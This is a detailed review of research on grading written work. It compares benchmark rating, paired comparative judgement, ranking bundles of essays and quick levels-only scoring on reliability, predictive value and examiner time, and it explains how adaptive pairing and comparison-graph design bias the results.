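In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) compared this method with paired comparison. They used 183 short texts in which Belgian pupils in their fifth or sixth year of primary school explained to an alien what a school is. They had the texts typed and corrected the spelling so that handwriting and spelling mistakes would not influence the raters.

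Fourteen education students were randomly assigned to one of the rating methods. After half an hour of training, two of them scored all the texts against five benchmarks set at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, and could give scores between or beyond these. Six others made 225 paired comparisons each after similar training, and another six did the same with only written instructions. Each text appeared in about 15 comparisons per group. Every rater worked for about four hours.

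| Method | Raters | Total time | Reliability of pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rating | 2 | about 8 hours | 0.91 |
| Paired comparison, trained | 6 | about 24 hours | 0.82 |
| Paired comparison, untrained | 6 | about 24 hours | 0.79 |

Benchmark rating was more reliable than paired comparison and took a third of the time. The estimated reliability of a single benchmark rater was 0.84, slightly higher than that of six people making paired comparisons. The methods seem to have measured much the same quality, since the benchmark scores correlated with the paired-comparison results at 0.87 for the trained group and 0.81 for the untrained group.

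The figures of 0.91 and 0.84 come from the agreement between just two people, who may have been unusually similar. An earlier experiment, in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023), found lower values. Students rated letters by primary school pupils against benchmarks, and without training, the reliability of a single rater was 0.64 for one writing task and 0.48 for another. In a second study, groups of five raters with 15 minutes of training reached 0.91 or 0.92 on letters for the same task as their benchmarks, which corresponds to a little under 0.7 for one rater and about 0.8 for two. Two such raters would still roughly match six people making paired comparisons, so benchmark rating would probably still take less time.

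The earlier experiment compared benchmark rating with a general impression on a scale from 1 to 10 and with a checklist of 15 features. Differences in raters' overall leniency accounted for 35% of the variation in the general-impression scores, but only 8% with benchmarks or the checklist. Yet raters did not agree significantly better on which letters were best. Benchmarks seem to give raters a common scale without settling their disagreements about quality. The rank correlations in the Ofqual study could not detect the benefit of a common scale.

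However, the benchmark scores in the 2024 study bunched in the middle of the scale, which is a weakness. About 76% of the scores fell between the benchmarks worth 85 and 115 points, while trained paired comparisons placed 43% of the texts in that range. Bouwer and colleagues regard the wider, nearly normal spread of the paired results as an advantage, especially for separating weak texts from very weak ones. But nobody knows how quality was distributed among these texts, so a normal distribution doesn't prove that the results are accurate.

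The bunching may come partly from the benchmarks themselves. Two experts had selected them to be 15 points apart. When the trained raters judged the same five texts in pairs, the order stayed the same but the distances changed:

| Benchmark score | Score from paired comparisons |
|---|---|
| 70 | 74 |
| 85 | 94 |
| 100 | 98 |
| 115 | 111 |
| 130 | 121 |

The second and third texts are 4 points apart in the right-hand column, while the first and second are 20 apart. A rater who trusts the official scores will therefore overstate some differences and understate others.

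The eight hours do not include preparing good benchmarks, which takes time and expertise. A school can reuse benchmarks for other topics, but they work less well for other kinds of writing. In the 2023 experiment, raters with benchmarks from persuasive letters were just as consistent on persuasive letters about a different topic. On letters of advice, the reliability for five raters fell from 0.92 to 0.84 with one set of benchmarks and from about 0.91 to 0.87 with the other. The second drop could be due to chance.

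Bouwer and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. A panel first compares a sample of texts in pairs, and the researchers use the resulting values to choose properly spaced benchmarks. Individual teachers then score the remaining texts against those benchmarks. The panel's work is worthwhile when there are many more texts to grade, since each one needs only one or two scores instead of ten or more comparisons.

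## English essays: whether comparison helps or only the number of graders

Exam boards usually pay for one mark per essay, while a comparison study collects ten or more judgments of each. So comparison may do well because it makes people judge better, or only because more people read each essay. Benton and Gallacher separated these explanations using 150 essays that examiners had both compared and marked.

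The 150 essays came from a 2014 GCSE exam in English Language (students in England take GCSEs at about 16). Each was a diary entry or blog post of about 500 words, worth up to 40 marks. In one earlier study, 16 examiners compared random pairs, and each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons. In another, 17 different examiners each marked all the essays.

### Making comparisons out of marks

Benton and Gallacher used the marks to build an artificial copy of the comparison study. They matched each examiner in that study with a marker and replaced every comparison the examiner had made with one based on that marker's marks. For example, if the first examiner had compared essays 131 and 20, the winner became whichever essay the first marker had given the higher mark. Benton and Gallacher picked the winner at random when the two marks were equal. They then calculated quality values as they would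 for a real comparison study.

The artificial comparisons had to come from many markers, because one marker's comparisons would only reproduce that marker's order. But both marks in each pair came from the same person, so leniency cancelled out as it does in a real comparison. The two datasets therefore contained the same pairs and the same number of judgments, and differed in whether the examiners had chosen between two essays or marked each one separately.

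To measure predictive value, Benton and Gallacher then correlated each set of results with the same students' marks on an English Language task done in school (128 students) and with their results for the whole English Literature GCSE (121 students).

| Method | Judgments per essay | English Language task | English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons | 13.4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
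| One mark | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, rescaled | 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, rescaled | 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of all markers | 17 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as the real ones. If people judged better by comparing, the real comparisons should have predicted those results better. Benton and Gallacher conclude that placing two essays side by side does not in itself improve judgment. Comparisons work better than a single mark because there are more of them and a statistical model combines them.

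With so few students, the margin of error on a difference between two of these correlations is roughly 0.1, so either kind of comparison could still have a modest advantage. Unlike the 17 markers, the examiners who made the real comparisons had marked this exam paper before, which should have favoured those comparisons.

But Benton and Gallacher estimate that marking took about 7 minutes per essay, while comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes. Each artificial comparison, made from two marks, therefore took about four times as much examiner time as a real one. The experiment suggests that a quick comparison is no better than a pair of careful marks, but doesn't show whether it is better than a pair of equally quick scores.

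### What rescaling and a second mark add

When Benton and Gallacher rescaled the marks to remove differences in examiners' leniency and spread, the advantage of real comparisons over a single mark shrank by about a third for the English Language task and by half for English Literature. Rescaling takes no examiner time. A more complex statistical model improved the marks by almost exactly the same amount.

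A second mark closed the rest of the gap. Two rescaled marks predicted slightly better than 13.4 comparisons per essay, and they took about 14 minutes instead of 23.5. The time for comparisons is based on 1.75 minutes per comparison for each of the two essays compared.

The marking time is a rough estimate because it relies on examiners' recall in a questionnaire. They reported spending about 11 minutes on two questions worth 40 and 14 marks. Dividing that time in proportion to the marks gives 8 minutes for the essay instead of 7, but marking it twice would still take only 16 minutes.

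The comparisons seem to have measured the same quality as the marks. Their results had a correlation of 0.80 with the average mark from all 17 markers. Because the comparisons had a reliability of 0.72, the highest correlation to expect was 0.85, even if the average mark were perfectly reliable. Benton and Gallacher also checked whether examiners used length as a shortcut when comparing essays. Very short essays did badly under both methods, and very long ones had no advantage under either.

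### Quick scores, pairs and bundles of ten

Benton and Gallacher ended by asking whether examiners could score much faster with a simpler mark scheme. Walland and Benton tested this with a method they call levels-only scoring. Examiners ordinarily choose a level for each of two criteria and then one of four marks within that level. In levels-only scoring, they stop after choosing the level. An essay gets 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, for a total out of ten.

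The researchers took 450 essays from a 2019 GCSE English Language exam and divided them into three sets of 150 with the same distribution of marks. They used a different set for each method so that examiners would not work faster on essays they already knew. Fifteen examiners took part, all of whom had marked this exam for at least three years:

- For paired comparison, each examiner judged 100 pairs.
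- For ranking, each examiner put eight bundles of ten essays in order.
- For levels-only scoring, ten of the examiners scored 75 essays each, so that every essay got five scores.

The researchers removed one examiner's comparisons and rankings because they conflicted too often with everyone else's. This left an average of 18.67 comparisons and 7.5 rankings per essay. To see how well fewer judgments would have done, they repeatedly discarded random parts of the data and averaged the results. They measured predictive value as the rank correlation between the essays' resulting order and the same students' marks for a similar essay in another paper of the exam.

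Software recorded the time for each task. A typical comparison took 3.65 minutes, a bundle of ten took 30.58 minutes, and a levels-only score took 3.13 minutes. For ordinary marking, the researchers used timing data from 5,431 real exam papers. Papers with an essay took 8.92 minutes longer to mark than similar papers where the student left the essay blank.

The hours for a whole exam follow from these times:

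hours = essays × judgments per essay × minutes per task / (essays per task × 60)

For 1,000 essays, ten comparisons per essay take 1,000 × 10 × 3.65 / (2 × 60) = 304 hours. Placing each essay in three bundles takes 1,000 × 3 × 30.58 / (10 × 60) = 153 hours, and three levels-only scores per essay take 1,000 × 3 × 3.13 / 60 = 157 hours.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
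|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Bundles of ten | 2 | 102 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
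| Bundles of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Bundles of ten | 5 | 255 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Bundles of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Levels-only scoring gave the most accuracy per hour. One levels-only score predicted almost as well as one ordinary mark for the same essays (0.62 against 0.63) and took about a third of the time. Choosing the exact mark within a level seems to take most of an examiner's time and add very little accuracy. An exam board could use the time saved to have two more examiners score each essay this way, which would raise the predictive value to 0.71 in about the time one ordinary mark takes.

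Comparison needed nearly twice as long as ordinary marking to reach 0.71. In the time ordinary marking takes, an exam board could collect about five comparisons per essay. Those comparisons would predict at about 0.64, the same as one ordinary mark for that set of essays.

These results help answer the question that the artificial comparisons did not settle, because the scores here were quick too. Examiners spent less time on each essay when comparing (1.8 minutes) than when scoring (3.1 minutes), but ten comparisons gave only about as much information as three scores. This is plausible, since a comparison records only which essay is better, while a levels-only score can take 11 values.

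### How firm the differences are

Three levels-only scores predicted significantly better than one ordinary mark of the same essays (one-sided p = 0.009), and so did the full set of comparisons (one-sided p = 0.004). The two-sided values, about 0.02 and 0.007, are also below the usual threshold of 0.05. Ranking was not significantly better than ordinary marking, even with all the data (p = 0.21).

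The evidence that the three new methods differ from each other is weaker. Because each method had its own essays, two predictive values would have to be about 0.12 apart to differ significantly. With all the data, the largest gap was 0.10, between pairs and bundles.

The sets also differed at baseline. Ordinary marks predicted the other essay at 0.64 in the set for pairs, 0.63 in the set for levels-only scoring and 0.60 in the set for ranking, so it is fairer to compare each method's gain over its own baseline. Three levels-only scores gained 0.08 and ten comparisons gained 0.07, while three ranked bundles lost 0.02. The difference of 0.10 between levels-only scoring and ranking could be chance, because its margin of error is roughly 0.11.

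Using marks on the other essay as the outcome may have favoured levels-only scoring, because examiners had given those marks using the detailed version of the same mark scheme. Walland and Benton report a follow-up in which examiners judged the other essay by comparison instead. The predictive value of paired comparison did not change, but the follow-up did not cover levels-only scores.

The time estimates have weaknesses too. The ordinary marking time comes from a real exam, while the other times come from an experiment with less pressure. The ordinary time also has a margin of error of about 7 to 11 minutes, and at 7 minutes, three levels-only scores would take about a third longer than one ordinary mark. The five examiners who did no levels-only scoring included the two slowest at comparing. Leaving them out would shorten the typical comparison by about 6%, far too little to change the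 result. Nobody measured the time needed to train and monitor examiners, which might be shorter for comparison because it needs no detailed mark scheme.

Levels-only scoring might do even better with rescaling, which Walland and Benton did not try. Differences in leniency accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, but the examiners differed a lot in how much of the scale they used, with standard deviations from 1.1 to 2.3 points.

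### High reliability and low predictive value

Ranking had the highest reliability (0.92) and the lowest predictive value. The reliability figures are hard to compare, because Walland and Benton calculated them differently for scores than for pairs and bundles. For scores, they split the variation into differences between essays (1.96), differences in leniency (0.10) and everything else (1.04). A single score therefore has a reliability of 1.96/3.10 = 0.63, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.84 for the average of three. For pairs and bundles, they divided the variance of the fitted quality values by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With a variance of 2.0 and an error variance of 0.4, their formula gives 2.0/2.4 = 0.83, while the usual formula for scale separation reliability gives 0.80. They chose theirs because it was more accurate in simulations with known true values.

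The choice of formula matters when there are few comparisons. With ten comparisons per essay, scale separation reliability was 0.66 instead of 0.75. These essays needed about 16 comparisons each, rather than ten, to reach the 0.8 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

Ranking's high reliability mostly reflects the number of readers. Each essay appeared in seven or eight bundles, while no essay got more than five levels-only scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 7.5 levels-only scores would have a reliability of 0.93, slightly more than ranking achieved. With three readers, reliability was 0.80 for ranking and 0.84 for levels-only scoring. As far as the two scales can be compared, ranking did not make individual examiners more consistent.

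The low predictive value is harder to explain. The weaker baseline in that set of essays partly explains it, but rankings with a reliability of 0.92 should still have clearly predicted better than a single mark. If two methods measure the same quality, predictive value grows with the square root of reliability. Earlier research suggests that one ordinary mark has a reliability of 0.61 to 0.73. Ordinary marks had a predictive value of 0.60 in this set, so the rankings should have reached 0.67 to 0.74, but they reached only 0.64.

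Chance could account for most or all of this shortfall. Or examiners who ranked ten essays at once may have relied on shared shortcuts, such as judging by the opening paragraph, which would make them agree more without making them more accurate. But the full rankings correlated with the ordinary marks about as well as the paired comparisons did (0.77 versus 0.76), so there is little sign that ranking measured something different.

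A bundle also contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. Ten essays form 45 pairs, so if each of 1,000 essays appears in three bundles, the rankings imply 13,500 comparisons. Ten actual comparisons per essay amount to only 5,000, yet they predicted better. If an examiner misreads one essay in a bundle, that single mistake may cause it to be ranked wrongly against several others.

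Benton and Gallacher also found that higher reliability did not mean better prediction. In a second set of comparisons of their 150 essays, software chose the pairs using earlier results. These comparisons had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs, but they predicted both of the students' other results less well.

### What examiners said about ranking ten essays

*Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) analysed questionnaires and interviews in which the same 15 examiners described their experiences. Several found ten essays too many to keep in mind. One was alert to differences at first but said that from the seventh essay on, "my mind started to lose track a little bit". Others had to reread essays or struggled with software that handled large bundles poorly.

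The examiners also ranked in different ways. Some read all ten essays before ordering them, while others placed each essay as they read it. Some skimmed the bundle for obviously good or bad essays to use as benchmarks. Others gave each essay a mark and then sorted the marks, although the instructions told them not to. Their rankings were scores without the distances between them, so the experiment did not fully separate ranking from scoring. Some examiners also used the mark scheme or a marking scale of their own when they compared pairs.

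About half of the examiners found comparing and ranking less demanding than ordinary marking, but about a fifth found ranking much more demanding. Seven found pairs less demanding than bundles, and three found them more demanding. Walland suggests smaller bundles, perhaps of three, but notes that larger ones should in theory yield more information per essay.

Working without marks spared one examiner the worry, familiar from ordinary marking, that a paper from ten scripts earlier had been marked too generously or too severely. Others missed the mark scheme and felt uneasy about relying on instinct. One suspected that examiners might choose less carefully if they knew nobody's decision was final.

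Several examiners worried about judging too fast. The typical time for a bundle of ten ranged from under 6 minutes for one examiner to 95 minutes for another. For pairs, speed did not clearly reduce agreement. Two examiners typically took less than a minute per pair, and their choices fitted the pooled order better than average. For bundles, the two fastest examiners fitted the pooled order worst, apart from the one whose data the researchers had removed. With so few examiners, this is only weak evidence that skimming does more harm when ranking bundles than when comparing pairs.

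### The reply from advocates of comparison

Advocates of comparison can point to an experiment in which comparing succeeded and scoring failed completely. In Jones and Wheadon's *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (2015), 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 from three schools assessed 24 answers to a question about fractions. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to compare two answers at a time and choose the one that showed the better understanding of fractions, and the others to rate one answer at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. Neither group had training or a mark scheme.

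| Correlation | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between schools, on average | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| With experts using the same method | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| With predicted maths grades (14 of the answers) | 0.72 | −0.03 |

The number of judgments cannot explain this difference. The pupils made 1,983 comparisons and 1,812 ratings. Each comparison covers two answers, so pupils looked at each answer about 165 times when comparing and 75 times when rating. But an average of 75 ratings should be very reliable if the individual ratings contain any useful information. Leniency cannot explain it either, because most pupils rated nearly all the answers, so a generous pupil would have raised the scores of almost all of them.

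The complete failure of the ratings is puzzling, since pupils who could recognise the better of two answers should have been able to give it a somewhat higher rating. Jones and Wheadon cite a review in which overall marks that students gave without criteria correlated with tutors' marks at 0.72 on average across 17 studies. The pupils may have misunderstood the slider or used it carelessly. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that rating without criteria generally fails.

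Jones and Wheadon say they did not intend their school experiment to test comparison against marking with a mark scheme. Scoring worked much better for an expert than for the pupils. The expert's ratings of the answers correlated at 0.70 with comparisons by eight experts. Comparing may therefore help people who have no standard in mind, such as untrained pupils, and do little for examiners who have spent years learning one. This would reconcile the school experiment with the results for English essays.

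Another reply, Jones's (2025) *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reversed Benton and Gallacher's approach by removing the statistical model from comparison studies. Raw scores from the comparisons were less reliable and valid than modelled ones in only about a fifth of cases. Comparison can evidently do well without an elaborate model, perhaps because a grader's leniency cancels out within each pair. The reanalysis does not address the other half of Benton and Gallacher's explanation, that comparison studies collect more judgments.

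Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, cites the school experiment as evidence that relative judgments can be more reliable than absolute ones, but also says that pupils' comparisons turn out so well largely because of the number of judgments. He acknowledges that advocates of comparative judgement, including himself, have written most of the research on it.

The English essays show the usual diminishing returns. Going from four to ten comparisons raised the predictive value by 0.10, and going from ten to almost 19 raised it by only 0.03. *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!* (Wheadon, 2018) claims more than the data support when it says that the reliability of comparison in the Ofqual history study kept increasing "exponentially" after five judgments per script.

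Jones's best argument concerns mathematics, where exam designers have avoided open-ended questions because examiners mark the answers inconsistently. Exams rely instead on short questions with definite answers, which leave little room for explanation or extended problem solving. If comparison lets examiners grade open-ended answers reliably enough, exams can test these abilities. English exams already consist largely of extended writing, so they don't gain this benefit by switching from scores to comparisons.

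## How the choice of items shown changes the result

A grader will rarely rank a terrible essay above an excellent one, but may do little better than chance with two essays of almost equal quality. An error rate therefore depends on the items as well as the graders. Suppose that graders behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and compare random pairs of essays. They will choose the better essay about 72% of the time if the essays' quality values have a standard deviation of 1, and about 83% of the time if the standard deviation is 2.

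### Wide gaps and close pairs

When two items differ widely in quality, graders look accurate, but their comparisons add little information because the winner is easy to predict. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, gives the usual measure of a comparison's information as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This value is largest when p is 0.5. The table gives it for several quality gaps, measured in logits, the unit of quality values in the Bradley–Terry model.

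| Gap in logits | Better item wins | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% |

Real examiners also choose more predictably when the gap in quality between scripts is wide. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, compared examiners' choices in ten trials, run with papers from the exam board OCR, with the same students' marks on their other papers in the subject. In one geography trial, examiners ranked scripts in bundles of four. When two students were 10 marks apart on the other paper, Gill's fitted equation gives about a 66% chance that examiners preferred the script of the student with the higher mark. The chance rises to 79% at 20 marks and 88% at 30. The true effect of a quality gap is probably steeper, since a student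 who is 20 marks ahead on one paper may be only slightly ahead on another.

Gill split the ten trials into 20 datasets. The correlation between examiners' choices and the mark gap on the other papers ranged from 0.22 in a sociology dataset to 0.63 in an English language dataset. It was 0.56 for a maths paper of many short, structured questions and 0.45 for English literature. The correlation also rises when a dataset contains more wide mark gaps, so the higher figure for maths doesn't show that maths examiners judge better.

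A fairer test uses the same pairs for both methods. For each pair that examiners had compared, Gill checked which script had the higher original mark. These mark-based choices agreed with the students' other results better than the examiners' choices did in 16 of the 20 datasets, or eight of the ten trials. The original marks had usually come from different markers, so differences in leniency should have put the mark-based choices at a disadvantage. However, the other results were also marks, so they may depend on the same things as the original marks. Marking a script also takes longer than comparing it.

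Structured papers can also be hard to compare. According to Research Matters' *The CJ landscape* (2022), an overview by the research division of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, some examiners could compare such papers only by marking them again and adding up the marks. In experiments with altered scripts, examiners also thought less of a script when a wrong answer was replaced with a blank, although the total mark stayed the same.

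### What a larger bundle adds

Ranking a larger bundle of essays produces many pairwise comparisons from one reading, but they are not independent, because misjudging one essay can affect several of them.

The effect on reliability is easiest to see when graders rank at random. In a random ranking of ten essays, each essay is equally likely to beat 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 of the others, so its number of wins has a variance of 8.25. Nine independent coin tosses would give a variance of only 2.25. A Bradley–Terry model that treats the implied pairs as independent expects 2.25 and attributes the rest to real differences in quality. The reported reliability is then roughly

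(8.25 − 2.25) / 8.25 = 0.73

although the rankings contain no information about quality at all. Adding more random bundles does not help, because the actual and the expected variance grow at the same rate.

For a bundle of k items, the actual variance is (k + 1)/3 times the expected variance. When the items are close in quality, dividing the number of implied pairs by this factor roughly estimates how many independent comparisons a ranking is equivalent to.

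| Bundle size | Implied pairs | Worth in independent comparisons | Reliability reported for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 45 | 12.3 | 0.73 |

Careful rankings have the same problem. If the true reliability is 0.70, treating pairs from the same ranking as independent raises the reported reliability to about 0.82 for bundles of four and about 0.92 for bundles of ten. These figures are calculations for items of similar quality, not measurements from real graders. Researchers can avoid the error by modeling whole rankings, for example with the Mallows model, instead of splitting them into pairs.

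The calculation also helps to explain why bundles of ten did poorly in Walland and Benton's experiment. Placing each of 1,000 essays in three bundles is worth only about 3,700 independent comparisons, fewer than the 5,000 in the paired design that predicted better. Much of the difference remains unexplained. In theory, bundles of ten should have been more efficient, since each is worth about twelve comparisons and took examiners only about as long as eight. The lost efficiency may be due to chance or to the difficulty of keeping ten essays in mind, which several examiners mentioned.

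Bundles of four seem to cause fewer problems. In Gill's data for one English language paper, examiners' choices correlated 0.57 with students' other marks when they compared pairs, and 0.37 when the choices were implied by rankings of four. But the two methods used different scripts, and the correlation for mark-based choices on the same pairs fell by a similar amount, from 0.66 to 0.47. The examiners' correlation was therefore about 0.1 lower than the mark-based one with either method. Gill saw no sign in the other trials that ranking four scripts produced worse choices than comparing two. However, these are comparisons of existing datasets, and a proper test would randomly assign graders to different bundle sizes.

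### Choosing pairs by earlier results

Adaptive pairing software uses earlier results to find close pairs, which can save work because close pairs give the most information. Kimbell describes a version developed at Goldsmiths, University of London, to assess 357 portfolios of school design work. The first round paired portfolios at random. In the next three rounds, the software paired portfolios that had won equally often. After that, it estimated quality values after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the better portfolio should win two times out of three.

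The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The fitted values had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97 in their adaptive study, in which 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. A reliability that high under adaptive pairing is therefore not good evidence that the judges agreed.

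Suppose a grader compares 96 equally good essays and picks every winner by tossing a coin. Each round pairs essays with the same number of wins, so after four rounds six essays have won every time. If the software then compares these six only with each other, no essay outside the group will ever have beaten one inside it. The Bradley–Terry model then sets no upper limit on the group's estimated lead, even though its members won only by luck.

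Random pairing would correct this mistake, because the six essays would then be compared with average ones and lose about half the time. After 20 rounds, each would typically have 12 wins and a value of only about 0.4. Real adaptive software does not isolate groups completely, so the gaps between values stay finite, but early luck still exaggerates them.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains why adaptive pairing can exaggerate differences in quality between items. Adaptive pairing is more likely than random pairing to produce data that lead to extreme values. The model does not correct for this, because it produces the same values from the same pairs and winners however the pairs were chosen. Its standard errors do not account for it either, so the extra spread looks like real variation in quality.

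### Adaptive pairing with real examiners

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with the same 150 English essays as Benton and Gallacher. The study included the random comparisons that Benton and Gallacher analysed and adaptive comparisons by 18 other examiners, about 14 per essay. These examiners also compared 20 of the essays in almost every possible pair, which showed how far apart those essays were in judged quality without adaptive selection.

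With the nearly complete set of comparisons, the estimated reliability of the adaptive results fell from 0.97 to 0.82. For the random pairs, the estimate was 0.70 in this early analysis and 0.72 in the later one.

Adaptive pairing stretched the scale about threefold. Hamilton and Tawn report that the quality values had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs and 1.52 with all the data combined. An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale, but 82% of the time on the combined scale.

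The corrected figure of 0.82 is still higher than 0.70, so adaptive pairing may have improved the results somewhat. But the scale from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for a different essay by the same students. Different examiners made the two sets of comparisons, so these small differences may be due to the examiners rather than the pairing.

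Another way to check a reported reliability is to have a second panel judge the same work. Kimbell describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the reliability was 0.95 but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two maths studies with the same software, the correlations were close to the reported reliabilities, so the inflation is not always large.

### Corrections for adaptive pairing

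The developers of the Goldsmiths software investigated the problem in 2018 with simulations of 100 items. Kimbell reports that they recommended pairing items at least 1.5 logits apart and not trusting the reliability figure until each item had been compared 15 times, or 12 times with a gap of 2.5 logits. Tom Bramley, who had first raised the problem, agreed that a gap of 1.5 logits was sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

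Adaptive pairing may not be worthwhile when the items are fairly close in quality. For a set with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs supply about 50% of the maximum information on average. Pairs exactly 1.5 logits apart supply 60%, a modest gain, and pairs 2.5 logits apart supply only 28%. Adaptive pairing can help more when the standard deviation is 6.6, the developers' figure for expert judges, because random pairs then supply only about 17%. But a figure that high may come from an adaptive study with a stretched scale.

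Hamilton and Tawn propose changing the calculation instead of the pairs. Most software already pulls extreme values towards the middle. The most common method does so by adding a small correction to each item's number of wins:

0.3 × (1 − 2 × share of its comparisons that the item won)

With random pairs, the best items win almost all their comparisons, so the correction is close to −0.3. Adaptive pairing matches them with other strong items, so they win only about half the time and the correction is close to zero, even though this is when the scale most needs correcting.

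Hamilton and Tawn compared this method with three other corrections. The one that worked best for adaptive pairs replaces the share of comparisons won with the item's average estimated probability of beating each of the other items. If that probability is 0.95, the correction is 0.3 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.27, even if the item has won only half of its actual comparisons. Using this correction is equivalent to giving every item a small fraction of an extra win against every other item, including those it was never compared with.

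In simulations with 100 items, 20 rounds and a true standard deviation of 2, all the corrections worked well for random pairs. When items were paired with others that had similar numbers of wins, only the correction based on average probabilities came close to 2. On the examiners' adaptive data, this correction reduced the standard deviation to 1.91, from 3.76 with the common method. Raising its constant from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation further to 1.43, within the range of 1.24 to 1.45 that the various corrections gave for the combined data. But the higher constant also lowered the standard deviation for random pairs to 1.15, which is probably too low. The right constant depends on how adaptive the pairing is, which users will rarely know in advance.

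For this reason, Hamilton and Tawn do not recommend the correction for every case. They favour a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulation and then corrects for it. In their tests with simulated data, it removed most of the bias whichever correction they had started from. But it requires the exact rules the software used to choose pairs. Those rules were not available for the examiners' data, so they could not try the bootstrap on that data.

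Random pairing is therefore safer for anyone who needs a trustworthy reliability figure, but it still needs enough data. Based on simulations with 20 to 100 items, Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per item, about four times as many as Kinnear and colleagues consider generally enough. The higher number is meant to give an accurate estimate of how widely the items vary, which takes more data than a usable order. Crompvoets and colleagues note that their recommendation depends partly on their simulation settings.

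### How the comparisons connect

The choice of pairs also affects how errors spread through the results. Researchers represent the chosen pairs with a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. The Bradley–Terry model needs a connected graph, but some connected graphs limit errors much better than others.

Suppose one team compares ten essays from one school in every possible pair, another team does the same with ten essays from a second school, and only one pair includes an essay from each school. This gives 45 + 45 + 1 = 91 pairs. If graders judge each pair ten times, they make 910 comparisons, but only ten are between essays from different schools. Even if the two essays in that pair are equally good, there is about a one-in-three chance that one of them wins at least seven of the ten. A result of 7 to 3 moves the estimated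 scores of all ten essays from one school by 0.85 logits relative to the other school's.

Shah and colleagues call this design a dumbbell. With d items, n comparisons and noise σ, they derived upper limits on the squared error, added up over all the items. Leaving out constants, the limits are:

dumbbell: d³ × σ² / n

every pair compared equally often: d² × σ² / n

Doubling the number of items without adding comparisons raises the limit eightfold for the dumbbell and fourfold for the complete design. To keep the average error per item constant, the dumbbell would need four times as many comparisons and the complete design twice as many.

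Upper limits only cap the errors, but the errors can be calculated exactly for a simpler model in which graders state, with some random error, how much better one item is than another. With 20 items and the same number of comparisons, a dumbbell design has about four times the squared error of the complete design. With 100 items, it has about 14 times the squared error.

A good design doesn't need every pair. Shah and colleagues show that the error also grows with d² when each item is compared with only a few others, as long as the graph has no bottleneck. With 100 items, comparing each one with ten others uses 500 different pairs instead of 4,950. Choosing pairs at random usually avoids a bottleneck. Very close adaptive pairing can create one, because an extreme version would compare each item only with its neighbours in the order. In the simpler model, the error of such a chain grows with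 d³, as it does for the dumbbell. These results are mathematical, and Shah and colleagues did not test different graphs with human graders.

### Who meets whom in peer grading

When graders rank larger bundles, a bundle graph connects each item to the bundles that contain it. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated three ways of distributing about 1,000 papers among an equal number of graders who made no mistakes. They combined the rankings with the Borda count and calculated the share of pairs in the right order.

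| Bundle size | Random bundles | Groups in which any two papers meet once | Closed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.7% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 92.1% | 81.6% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 87.3% |

In a closed group of six, six students all rank the same six papers. The best paper gets the maximum of 36 points whether the group is strong or weak. Each paper is compared with only five others, rather than the up to 30 possible with random bundles. Ranking twelve papers in closed groups works no better than ranking four in random bundles.

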